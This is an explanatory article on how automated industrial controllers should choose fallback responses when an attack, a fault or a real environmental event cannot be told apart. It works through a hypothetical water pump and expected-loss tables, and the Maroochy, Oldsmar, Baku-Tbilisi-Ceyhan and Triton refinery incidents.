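# How autonomous systems should act when sabotage and natural anomaly look identical

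## What the machine sees and the responses open to it

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person to approve each step. Water works, pipelines, power grids, aircraft and driverless cars all contain such systems. In industry, the usual form is the industrial control system, which consists of the computers, sensors and actuators (pumps, valves, switches) that run a physical process. Researchers use the term embodied AI for AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a robot or vehicle. All these machines depend on their readings, and occasionally one is abnormal. An attack, a breakdown or a real change in the surroundings could have caused it. Designers have to decide in advance what the machine does in the minutes or hours before anyone knows the cause.

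Suppose a controller runs the pump that feeds a small town's water main and holds the pressure near 5 bar. At three in the morning, the reading drops to 2 bar within a few seconds. Someone may have broken into the network and sent a forged reading, the pressure sensor may have failed, or frost may have split the main. The controller has only the pressure reading to go on, and it is 2 bar in all three cases. If the reading is forged or the sensor has failed, the main is intact and the town needs the pump, but if the main has split, every minute of pumping adds to the flooding in the street.

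In Minnesota towns, this symptom has had more than one cause. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reports that attackers hit more than 30 of the state's community water systems in two days in late July 2026. In the town of Braham, the first sign was a pump that a local operator found not working on a Monday morning, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). In a joint alert described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency attributed lost water pressure and flooding to remote tampering with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* describes another occasion, when a computer malfunction lowered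 pressure in several Minneapolis suburbs and led to an order to boil drinking water. The mayor of New Hope asked about hacking and was told there was no evidence of it.

### Three kinds of cause

An anomaly is a reading or behaviour outside what the system expects, whatever its cause. An attack is an act meant to make a system misread its situation or misbehave, and sabotage is an attack meant to damage or disrupt. A fault is an unintended defect or failure in a sensor, actuator, computer or program. An environmental event is a real and unusual condition outside the system, such as ice, a power cut or a solar storm.

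The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts threats to industrial systems in much the same way, but adds a class for honest mistakes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives the example of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a target value. When choosing a response, such mistakes can be grouped with faults, because nobody makes them on purpose or will adapt them to the machine's reaction.

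Some of these labels depend on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the pump controller, a split main is an environmental event, even if rust caused it. For the utility that owns the pipe, the rust is a fault within the system. Causes also combine. An attacker who forges a reading leaves the main full, but one who tampers with the pump, as in Minnesota, can cause a real loss of pressure that an uncompromised sensor then reports correctly.

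Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis is finding out what caused it. Most automatic tools only detect. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in networks of small power sources such as rooftop solar panels and batteries. An anomaly detector can show that something is abnormal, but a team of analysts then has to work out the cause by hand, which takes a long time. In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) asked 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers whether they had any way to tell an attack from a fault, and 18 had none. The sample is small and partly academic, but it included engineers from working steel and water plants.

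The diagnosis matters because faults and attacks need different remedies. Repair restores a system after a fault. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Barbeau, Carle and colleagues, 2019) points out that after an attack the equipment may be sound and only look broken, so repairing it achieves nothing. People have mistaken each for the other. Staff at Maroochy in Australia took an attack for faults, and officials at Oldsmar in Florida reported a probable error as an attack.

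### Identical to one observer, for now

Whether two causes look identical depends on the observer, the sensors and the moment. Ahmed and colleagues published pressure readings from two sensors in a water-distribution testbed, one recorded during a staged leakage attack and the other during a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector monitoring the pressure could not tell them apart. A person standing beside the pipes would have had other evidence, as would a detector with access to the network traffic, where a forged message may leave traces that a dead sensor does not.

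Most research on diagnosis adds such viewpoints. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, place one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant, and prove that under their model the pair responds differently to a fault and to an attack on the data. Ahsan and colleagues add the computer side by tracing how a measurement travels through the control program until it affects a command, then checking that path against known patterns of attack and failure. They tried the method on case studies resembling past incidents, one of which explores how it can name the wrong cause. Control theorists have also worked out a formal condition under which no analysis of the same readings can help.

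Waiting can also help separate causes, since a passing glitch ends and a flooded street gets reported. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults tend to be sudden and random, while attackers persist for longer in order to do real damage. This hypothesis is shaky because some faults, such as a cut wire, also persist, and an attacker can imitate a passing fault. They criticise an earlier method for leaving out that kind of attacker.

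Waiting can also do serious harm. On 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The control room in Edmonton received a series of alarms and saw an unusual drop in pressure. Canada's National Energy Board found that the company wrongly attributed the alarms to column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms in the oil where pressure is low. More pumping closes such a pocket, but if the line has ruptured, it pushes out more oil. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the rupture went unrecognised for over 17 hours. In that time the company started the line twice, and those two startups released 81 percent of the estimated 843,444 gallons that escaped.

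Enbridge already had a rule against this. In 1991 its staff had attributed another set of alarms to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping oil into a broken line in Minnesota for more than an hour. The company then adopted a ten-minute limit, according to an NTSB passage quoted in The Tyee (2012). Such a limit sets a default for undiagnosed anomalies by restricting how long operators may look for a harmless explanation. Enbridge's operators exceeded the limit in 2010.

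### Five responses and what each one needs

A fallback is any prepared response that replaces normal operation. Five are common, and each works only under certain conditions.

The oldest response is the fail-safe stop. When something fails, a fail-safe system goes to its safe state, the one that does the least harm, such as a plant shut down or a vehicle parked. Many refineries and chemical plants have a separate controller, the safety instrumented system, whose only task is to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. A fail-safe stop works only if a safe state exists and the machine can reach it. Barbeau and colleagues give the cooling of a nuclear reactor as an example of a function that nobody can switch off. An aircraft also cannot stop safely in mid-flight.

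Whether a state is safe also depends on the systems around it. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", and adds that judging this often requires looking at the surrounding systems. A car that pulls over after a fault, for example, relies on other drivers to steer around it. A stop can also be safe without being secure. NIST's glossary entry for *fail safe* notes that the failure might still cause a security compromise. For example, stopping the pump does not remove an intruder who is already in the network.

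A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a failure. Stolte and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring the system to keep at least its normal performance. Their scheme scores a system 1 if it is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 (fail-safe) if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 (fail-unsafe) otherwise. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it meets the performance requirement and fail-degraded if it does not.

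One example is a car whose steering has two electric motors and no mechanical link to the wheel. If motor A fails, it goes limp, which is a fail-safe stop for that motor. If motor B can supply the full steering force alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational, meaning it keeps working despite the failure.

Redundancy means using several sensors or computers for one task, so that they can check or replace one another. Its weakness is that it depends on them failing independently. Stolte and colleagues attach each of their labels to a particular combination of faults, and note that car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time. An attacker can cause several at once. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, and Ahmed and colleagues expect redundant sensors to help only if the attacker has not reached all of them. If three pressure gauges report over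 one network, the others can still provide readings when one corrodes, but an intruder on that network could probably falsify all three.

Reduced operation lies between stopping and carrying on. Engines have a "limp-home" mode that lets a driver finish a trip at low speed. NIST's glossary entry for *fail soft* describes a related idea, in which a system ends the non-essential functions that a failure affects and keeps the rest. Reduced operation needs a level of output that is tolerable under every cause that is still possible. Running at half speed, for example, helps little if it still floods the street. Designers also need to know beforehand which functions are essential.

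Some machines can switch to a simpler controller. The driverless car in the paper by Stolte and colleagues has an emergency-stop system called Safe Halt, separate from the normal driving functions. A waterworks might keep a local controller, with no network connection, that runs the pump on a fixed timetable. The simple controller must not share the suspect sensor or software with the main one, and its few functions must be good enough for as long as it is in control.

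Escalation passes the decision to a person, either on site or remote. In Minnesota, Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their water and wastewater services going with manual procedures, WaterWorld reports. According to NIST, human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but people may not be able to act fast enough for some processes. The person needs both time and better information than the machine had. The Edmonton control room had 17 hours but the wrong explanation. Escalation is also incomplete because the pump still has to do something until a person responds.

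### Costs under each cause

The best response depends on how much harm each option would do if the cause turned out to be an attack, a fault or a real event. Ahmed and colleagues interviewed people who described some of these harms. A plant may shut down for hours if it is thought to be under attack, so mistaking a fault for an attack can idle whole units and cause panic. When people mistake an attack for a fault, they underestimate the damage.

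The table applies this to the pump, using invented numbers that can be read as thousands of dollars. The town has no second pressure gauge, so "running on" means keeping the pump at its usual speed and ignoring the reading, a crude form of fail-operational running. "Escalation" means doing the same until an operator arrives and finds the cause.

| Response | Attack: forged reading, main intact | Fault: dead sensor, main intact | Environmental event: split main |
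|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | 40 (town loses water, intruder still inside) | 30 (town loses water for nothing) | 10 (flooding soon ends) |
| Run on at usual speed | 20 (water flows, intruder goes unnoticed) | 2 (someone replaces a sensor) | 100 (street floods until morning) |
| Run at low speed | 12 (weak supply, less scope for harm) | 5 (weak supply) | 40 (slower flood) |
| Switch to the local timetable box | 6 (intruder loses the pump) | 4 (clumsy but adequate supply) | 90 (box pumps into the break) |
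| Call an operator and run on meanwhile | 10 (operator finds the intrusion) | 3 (a night call-out) | 50 (flood lasts until the operator arrives) |

No row is lowest in every column, so the best response depends on how likely each cause is. Suppose that, based on past experience, the chance of a dead sensor is 90 percent, of a split main 8 percent and of an attack 2 percent. The expected loss of a response is the sum of its loss under each cause times the probability of that cause. For stopping, this is 0.02 × 40 + 0.90 × 30 + 0.08 × 10 = 28.6. It is 10.2 for running on, 7.9 for low speed, 10.9 for the timetable box and 6.9 for calling the operator, so the controller should call the operator.

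A hard frost makes a split main a more likely explanation for the 2 bar reading, and a dead sensor a less likely one. If the probability of an attack stays at 2 percent, low speed has a lower expected loss than calling the operator once the probability of a split main exceeds about 17 percent. Above about 46 percent, stopping has the lowest expected loss. The outside temperature can therefore change the right response even though the reading is the same and the cause is still unknown.

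Suppose the town buys a second gauge, far enough down the main to show reliably whether the main is intact. The controller can then stop when the main has split and keep running when it has not, which lowers the expected cost at the original odds from 6.9 to 3.0. A perfect diagnosis, which would also separate attack from fault, would lower it only to about 2.7. Researchers find separating attack from fault the hardest problem, but in this town it would help little on the night itself. It matters a good deal the next morning, when somebody has to decide between replacing the sensor and searching the network.

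Sometimes the controller can choose a response without diagnosing the cause. If the town has a full water tower, the pump can stop for a day without anyone running out of water. The loss from stopping might then be 5 under an attack and 1 under a fault. It would still be 10 under a split main, because the tower would also drain through the broken pipe. Each of these figures is now the lowest in its column, so the controller should stop the pump however likely each cause is, as long as the tower still has water.

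A water tower can make a plant shutdown much less harmful. Braham's well and treatment plant shut down in the July attacks, and Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, credit the water tower with saving the town. New Hope's tower would normally have served as the backup when a computer failed there, but it was out of use for sandblasting and repainting. A shutdown that would have done little harm in earlier years was therefore serious that week, and a controller with a fixed default could not have accounted for the change.

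### A default that someone can provoke

The weakest step in the calculation is treating the 2 percent for an attack like the other two figures. Maintenance records show how often sensors fail, and frost follows the weather. Neither sensor failure nor frost depends on what the controller does next. NIST similarly says that environmental events are well understood, even though they vary in size and frequency, while adversarial threats depend on the adversary's resources and on undiscovered weaknesses. An attacker can also time an attack according to how the machine is likely to respond. Barbeau and colleagues say that adversaries can use knowledge of a system's countermeasures and of how predictable its feedback is.

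So an outsider who can predict the default can also provoke it. Suppose that on nights of hard frost, split mains cause 60 percent of such readings, dead sensors 38 percent and attacks 2 percent. Stopping then costs 18.2 on average and low speed, the next best option, costs 26.1, so the town has its controller stop the pump whenever the reading drops on such a night. Anyone able to produce a false reading can now cut off the water, at a cost to the town of 40, without touching the pump. The rule makes an attack more attractive, so the 2 percent figure behind it is out of date. Suppose attacks came to account for half of these readings, with split mains and dead sensors sharing the other half in the same 60 to 38 ratio. Stopping would then cost 28.9 on average and low speed 19.2, so the method that led the town to choose stopping would favor low speed instead.

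A rule to carry on regardless can also be exploited, because a controller that always disregards low readings will ignore a real loss of pressure that someone has caused deliberately. Keeping the rule secret would not solve much, since operators, suppliers and regulators all need to know what the machine will do.

One option is to ignore the probability of an attacker and compare the worst figure in each row. Stopping and low speed then tie for best at 40, followed by the operator at 50, the timetable box at 90 and running on at 100. But this test ignores the dead sensor, which is by far the most common cause, so a town that follows it will often go short of water needlessly.

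It is usually better to make an attack less harmful and harder to carry out than to guess at the attacker's intentions. With a full tower, the town's loss from a provoked stop is 5 instead of 40, and an intruder who wants dry taps has to wait until the tower runs out. With a second gauge on a separate line, an attacker has to falsify more readings at once. Both measures are also worth having for frost and dead sensors alone, so their value does not depend on how likely anyone thinks an attack is.

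## Maroochy and Oldsmar: an attack taken for faults and a probable error reported as an attack

In early 2000 someone was tampering with the sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, while the staff spent weeks looking for a fault. Maroochy was a rural and tourist district of about 120,000 people, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, uses the court record to describe the district's newly installed control system. Each of 142 pumping stations had a small computer that started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms and took instructions by radio from a central computer. Vitek Boden, an engineer, had been site supervisor for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but the council turned him down in January 2000.

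### Maroochy from January to April 2000

The first faults appeared in late January, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the case. The central computer lost contact with some stations, pumps did not run when they should have, and station settings changed. Some alarms were false, while others never reached the central computer. The system had previously recorded at most three or four faults a day, but the number now rose sharply.

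The council suspected the new system and called Hunter Watertech back to reinstall and check it. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage, later said that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. According to Crawford (2006), in *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, operations coordinator Mark Tripcony told a conference that staff had suspected poor software or a neighbouring control system. Both were sensible guesses about new equipment. Engineers at a refinery also looked for a fault after the first of the Triton shutdowns in 2017.

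The reinstallation did not fix the faults. The system kept no log, so the engineers could see that a pump had stopped but had little way to tell which message had stopped it. In early February they installed a program that recorded all the traffic on the radio network. On 16 March, 37 days later by Idaho National Laboratory's count, they confirmed that a person was causing the faults, but they did not yet know who.

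The faults then became more frequent and more severe, until the central computer could no longer control the stations properly. The council sent crews out to run pumps by hand. On 26 March sewage overflowed, ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and entered a tidal canal. On the evening of 23 April an intruder disabled the alarms at four stations. At about 10 pm police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop, a two-way radio and a pumping-station computer in it. The 23 April intrusion was the last, but so many problems had built up in the system that the fault rate did not return to normal until October.

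The sources disagree about when the attack began. Abrams and Weiss date the faults from 9 February and link the convictions to acts from about 28 February. If they are right, the jury never had to decide what caused the January faults, and some of those could have been ordinary defects in a new installation. Accounts of the arrest also differ. Abrams and Weiss attribute it to a traffic violation in one passage, but say in another that Boden was already under surveillance. Tripcony described private investigators watching the bridges and overpasses on the way to Brisbane, followed by a police chase.

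Estimates of the spill differ by a factor of nine or more. Idaho National Laboratory gives 211,337 gallons for the March overflow, which is exactly 800,000 litres, the figure Abrams and Weiss give for all of Boden's attacks together. Smith (2001), in *Hacker jailed for revenge sewage attacks*, wrote of millions of litres, and Crawford of millions of gallons. The lower figure is more credible because it is specific and comes from the two most detailed accounts, although they probably share a source. The shire treated about 35 million litres of sewage a day, so 800,000 litres was a little over 2 percent of one day's flow. Even so, an environmental official reported dead marine life and a creek that had turned black.

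The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Crawford also cites at least A$75,000 for new locks at every pumping station, which may overlap with the council's spending on extra security.

### How the log led to a diagnosis

A forged message can look the same to the central computer as a bad message from a broken pumping station. Hunter Watertech's investigator, Mr Yager, needed a way to tell them apart. His recordings suggested that the messages corrupting the system came from station 14, but when he went there he found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3.

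If the computer at that station had been defective, its bad messages would have arrived under its new number, 3. On 16 March bad messages arrived under number 14, which no real station was using any more, so a defect in the station could not explain them. Yager could tell the difference from the log because the real station used the new number and an outsider would not know about the change.

Yager altered his program to exclude the false messages, which worked for a while, but then his computer briefly lost its connection to the network and the intruder came back under a different number. This was further evidence of sabotage, because a broken transmitter does not change its number when someone blocks it. Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April on which Boden drove around the area sending commands, so the engineers had many chances to watch the intruder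 react.

Tripcony remembered differently how the attack was recognized. Late one night, a systems engineer was adjusting the settings of some pumping stations and noticed them changing back for about half an hour. Alone, this is weaker evidence of an attack than Yager's test, because a controller that reloads its stored settings could also undo an engineer's work. Stringfellow's account rules out that explanation, since he said that after the reinstallation the settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically.

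At the trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or a mistake by council employees could have produced some of the messages in the log. He pointed to three sets of identical messages, sent on one day under three different numbers. The prosecution attributed only one set to him. Yager and another engineer testified that the other two came from maintenance staff who were trying to repair the damage. The repairs had left log entries that closely resembled the attack's, and the court needed people who knew about the maintenance work to tell them apart.

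Boden's laptop provided a second record, which the engineers had not made. Its start-up and shut-down times were consistent with the attack times in Yager's log, and Tripcony said the last messages on it matched the radio recordings exactly. According to Queensland Judgments, the jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts and he received two years in prison. The Court of Appeal considered whether the evidence could support the verdicts. It allowed his appeal in part and set aside six of the convictions, although Abrams and Weiss list the appeal as rejected.

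### What each response achieved at Maroochy

The reinstallation did not fix the pumps, as Barbeau and colleagues would predict for equipment that only looks broken, but its failure was some evidence of an attack. Suppose that a clean reinstallation cures four out of five installation faults and never stops an intruder. If the staff had first put the chance of an attack at 2 percent, as in the pump example, the failed reinstallation would have raised it to about 9 percent. That is too low to call the police, but high enough to justify looking for evidence that a repair crew would not normally collect.

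Logging was worth doing whether the cause was an attack or a fault, even though it did not directly affect the flow of sewage. A software defect would also have left a pattern in the recordings. Abrams and Weiss say that the Maroochy equipment could not record enough for fault-finding or a forensic investigation. They add that staff might have caught the attack earlier if they had regularly done the kind of investigation Yager carried out. A log kept since the installation would also have given the engineers normal traffic for comparison, and might have shown what caused the January faults.

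Analysing a log takes time, however, and the pumps had to keep running during those 37 days because households went on producing sewage and the stations would otherwise have overflowed. Manual operation does not depend on the radio network, so it works whether the messages are forged or garbled. But it was difficult with 142 stations spread over more than 1,100 square kilometres, and Idaho National Laboratory calls it an insufficient workaround. Some Minnesota cities did keep their water running by hand in 2026. A station that could ignore the radio and start its pump whenever the sewage reached a certain level would not have needed a crew.

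The engineers confirmed the cause ten days before the overflow and 38 days before the arrest. Once the council knew to look for a person, it hired investigators, but it did not regain control of the pumps, because the intruder could still reach them by radio. The council had no response ready that would shut an intruder out, so even a correct diagnosis helped little for weeks, rather than for one night as in the pump example.

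Crawford reports that the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the water service until the service let slip that it believed it was the victim of a hacker. The regulator had no access to the log, so a sewage spill looked like the result of a badly run sewer.

### Oldsmar on 5 February 2021

At Oldsmar, Florida, by contrast, an error was probably mistaken for an attack. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes the incident, at a water treatment plant serving 15,000 customers. The plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to its water to control acidity. At about 8 am an operator saw the mouse cursor on his screen move slightly. He was not alarmed, because supervisors often looked at the system remotely. At 1:30 pm the cursor moved again, and the sodium hydroxide setting rose from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water with that much lye can burn or kill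 anyone who drinks it.

The operator immediately put the setting back, before the plant's software had detected the change. Staff then switched off the remote access program and notified the authorities. The change did not affect the water supply. Plant officials said that the higher dose would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the drinking supply, and the plant had alarms to warn staff of dangerous chemical levels.

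The following Monday the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, held a press conference with the mayor and the city manager. "It's a bad actor," he said, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* The officials also said that several safety systems would have prevented real harm, but the headlines were about hackers trying to poison a town.

In 2023 the FBI told CyberScoop that its investigation could not confirm that "a targeted cyber intrusion" started the incident. This statement does not rule out an intruder or identify anyone else as the cause.

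Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, went much further. He told a conference of public administrators in March 2023 that after four months of investigation "the FBI conclusion was it didn't happen". He said the employee credited with catching the change had probably made it himself by banging on his keyboard. ABC Action News opened its report by attributing this explanation to both Braithwaite and the FBI, but the FBI spokesperson it cites confirmed only that investigators could not establish a cyberintrusion. The sheriff's office said its case was still open.

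A typing error is still a good explanation. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates security information among utilities, suggested early on that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. With two zeros left over, typing 111 gives 11,100, the figure in Idaho National Laboratory's account, and typing 110 gives 11,000, the figure CyberScoop reports.

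This explanation has two versions. In the centre's version, an authorised person was connected to the system, which would fit the moving cursor if a supervisor was working from home. In Braithwaite's, the operator did it at his own desk, which makes the cursor movement he reported harder to explain. No published log supports either version. Idaho National Laboratory says that staff probably shared user names and passwords, so a login record might show that somebody had connected but not who. At Maroochy, the log became decisive only after Yager had ensured that the real and false stations would appear under different numbers.

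### Why the operator did not need to know the cause

The operator's choice was easy because the anomaly was in a setting. A setting is an instruction to the plant, so 11,100 parts per million of lye is dangerous whoever entered it. The right response to a low pressure reading, by contrast, depends on whether the reading is true. The table compares the three steps taken at Oldsmar. Its last column allows for the possibility that the water really did need more lye, since the plant draws on brackish groundwater and the correct dose varies.

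| Step | An intruder changed the setting | An employee made a slip | The water needed somewhat more lye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the setting back to 100 | Removes the danger unless the intruder returns | Removes the danger | Dose slightly low until someone raises it |
| Switch off remote access | Shuts the intruder out | Supervisors have to come to the plant | Supervisors have to come to the plant |
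| Announce a hack | Warns other utilities | Misleads them | Misleads them |

Reversing the setting is the best immediate step in the first two columns and does very little harm in the third, because no plausible change in the groundwater would require 111 times the usual dose. If 100 had turned out to be too low, the staff could easily have raised the setting again in smaller steps.

A controller could apply much the same rule automatically by holding any very large change until a second employee approves it. Setting the permitted range is more difficult. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the Oldsmar system accepted a wide range of values because the groundwater varies. Limiting how much the dose can change in one step would suit such a plant better than a fixed maximum, although an intruder could get around the limit with a series of small changes.

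The delay of 24 to 36 hours protected Oldsmar because, even if the operator had been away from his screen, the staff would still have had a day to notice the change. The alarms would have helped, but a plant should not rely on alarms alone, since the intruder at Maroochy was able to switch them off. When the engineer at Maroochy corrected the settings, they went back to the wrong values within the same half-hour. A correction lasts only if nobody is working against it, so turning off the remote access at Oldsmar was a sensible second step even though there may have been no intruder to exclude.

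Officials announced a hack three days into an investigation that lasted about four months. The announcement was the only step whose value depended on whether the cause was an attack or an error. The plant lost little because nobody shut it down. The larger effect was on policy. CyberScoop reports that the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cited Oldsmar at a budget hearing in support of a $1 billion grant programme, and that an Environmental Protection Agency official mentioned it when announcing new rules for water utilities.

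In defence of the announcement, the plant did have security weaknesses. It was running Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting the year before, and Braithwaite admitted that state specialists had found many vulnerabilities. Jennifer Lyn Walker of the Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center argued that similar gaps exist across the sector and that the incident drew useful attention to them. Officials could have achieved most of that benefit with a warning that would have remained true whatever the FBI found: a dangerous setting had appeared, they did not know why, and other utilities should check their remote access.

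### The 2008 pipeline explosion and the CyOTE method

Sometimes the cause stays in dispute for years. On 5 August 2008 the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline, which runs from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey, exploded near the Turkish town of Refahiye. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the explosion lists equipment failure, terrorism and a cyber attack as possible explanations. Inspectors had found welds outside their tolerances, and the leak detection system had been prone to failure. The claim of a cyber attack comes from a 2014 Bloomberg article that relied on anonymous sources.

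The operators did nothing for 40 minutes because the alarm notifications had failed. An unreliable detection system and deliberate interference would explain that failure equally well, so it does not help much in choosing between the explanations. Once the operators knew of the fire, they closed the valves on either side of it, which made sense under all three explanations. They let the fire burn out, which took until 9 August, and the pipeline resumed normal operation on 25 August.

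Most of Idaho National Laboratory's work on the explosion describes an attack in detail, so it is easy to misread. The laboratory states that the attack is a training scenario and does not represent what happened. Its analysts date the imaginary intruder's first entry to February 2007, when the concerns about maintenance began. Because they built the scenario to fit the known facts, its fit with those facts is not evidence of an attack.

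The laboratory wrote all three of its reports for Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment (CyOTE), a programme it runs for the US Department of Energy with energy companies. CyOTE asks staff who notice an anomaly to treat it as a possible sign of an attack and look for other signs. An operator may have seen a setting change, a network specialist an unusual login, and a storekeeper a missing piece of equipment. None of these means much alone, so staff are asked to combine them, compare them with a library of signs from past cases, check the logs and other traces that such an attack would leave, and then decide whether the cause was malicious. The programme calls noticing a sign "perception" and recognising its cause "comprehension".

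This would have been useful at Maroochy, where the contractor's equipment was missing and Boden's car was often near the pumping stations. The control system could not have detected either. The method also gives staff a reason to start collecting evidence before a repair has failed. But it is meant to diagnose the cause, so a plant that adopts it still needs a rule for how to run the pumps in the meantime.

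By the programme's own counts, the probable typing error at Oldsmar gave far clearer warning of an attack than the real attack at Maroochy did, which suggests a weakness in the programme. Idaho National Laboratory lists 16 early signs of attack for Maroochy, of which staff were likely to notice only three, and 21 for Oldsmar, of which they were likely to notice 20. This is because the laboratory published its Oldsmar analysis in December 2022, before the FBI's statement, and counted a login and a moving cursor as signs of an intruder. Yet the same analysis acknowledges that supervisors regularly logged in from home.

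A sign helps with diagnosis only if it is more common under one cause than under another. Remote logins were routine at Oldsmar, so seeing one should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the likelihood of an attack. At Maroochy, a message from a station number that no longer existed was strong evidence of an attack, because an ordinary fault would almost never produce it. To use a library of past attacks well, staff also need to know how often the same signs appear when nobody is attacking, which they can learn only from logs of ordinary operation.

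## The Triton shutdowns of 2017: a refinery that stopped before anyone knew why

In 2017 a Saudi refinery shut down twice, about two months apart, without anyone giving the order. Engineers blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical problem and restarted the plant. After the second, investigators found malware, which security companies named Triton or Trisis, targeting the equipment that had shut the plant down. Operators in the refinery's control room had seen nothing unusual, unlike the operator at Oldsmar, who could see a wrong number on his screen.

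### Why a refinery has a separate safety system

A refinery's ordinary control system holds temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. Its safety instrumented system compares critical readings with fixed limits and, if one goes past its limit, brings the process to a safe state, for example by closing valves. Engineers call this a trip. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that a trip should not reset itself without good justification, so a person normally decides when to restart the plant.

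People are too unreliable to be responsible for stopping the process. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. E&E News, an energy news service, compares the refinery's safety controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, to a household circuit breaker. If enough devices detect a problem, they stop the process without waiting for approval.

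Requiring sensors to agree before a shutdown reduces needless stops. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1 time in 100, independently of the others. A system that relies on one sensor has the same error rate. A system that follows the majority errs only when at least two sensors are wrong together, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. This applies to both missed dangers and false alarms. The calculation fails if one cause can affect all three sensors, as with gauges that share a network.

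The same worry about shared causes is the main reason to keep the safety system separate from normal control. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) lists the reasons behind the industry standard, IEC 61511. A failure in the control system should not disable the protection against that failure, and changes to control software or data should not affect the safety system. Engineers also change the control system far more often, and separation means they don't have to re-examine the safety system each time.

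In older plants the two systems often had no connection. Many newer plants put them on a common network, sometimes with one workstation for programming both, and a few run both on the same controller. The association warns that each step of integration adds security risk. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), which the research organisation MITRE prepared for the US Defense Department, says the Saudi refinery had not separated its safety network properly.

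### The shutdowns of June and August

The official account rests on allegations in an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in March 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and others broke into a foreign refinery's systems between May and September 2017. Prosecutors allege that the group designed its malware to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, but that it instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

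The prosecutors did not name the refinery. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and E&E News identifies it as Petro Rabigh, a large refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea.

Jeffries and colleagues say that the refinery's main support team for the safety system did not at first recognise a security problem. The owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown, gave more detail at a conference in January 2019. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), the first shutdown involved one controller and came on a Saturday evening in June, when few staff were at work. The inquiry that followed, which included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no security analysis, concluded that the controller had malfunctioned,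 and the plant resumed normal operation.

Gutmanis and Schneider Electric disagree about Schneider's role in missing the sabotage. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says that Schneider collected logs from the controller, studied them in its lab and fixed what it took for a mechanical fault. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. By its account, the owner removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, but cutting the power had already erased their memory. Schneider said it could therefore test only whether the parts worked, and it returned them after finding that they did.

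The second shutdown came at 7:43 pm on Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend. Dark Reading dates it to 7 August, but Schneider and E&E News give the 4th. Two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, but the engineers on duty noticed nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the trouble affected six controllers, some of which protected the burners and the sulfur recovery unit. The worst outcome there would have been an explosion or a release of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill within moments.

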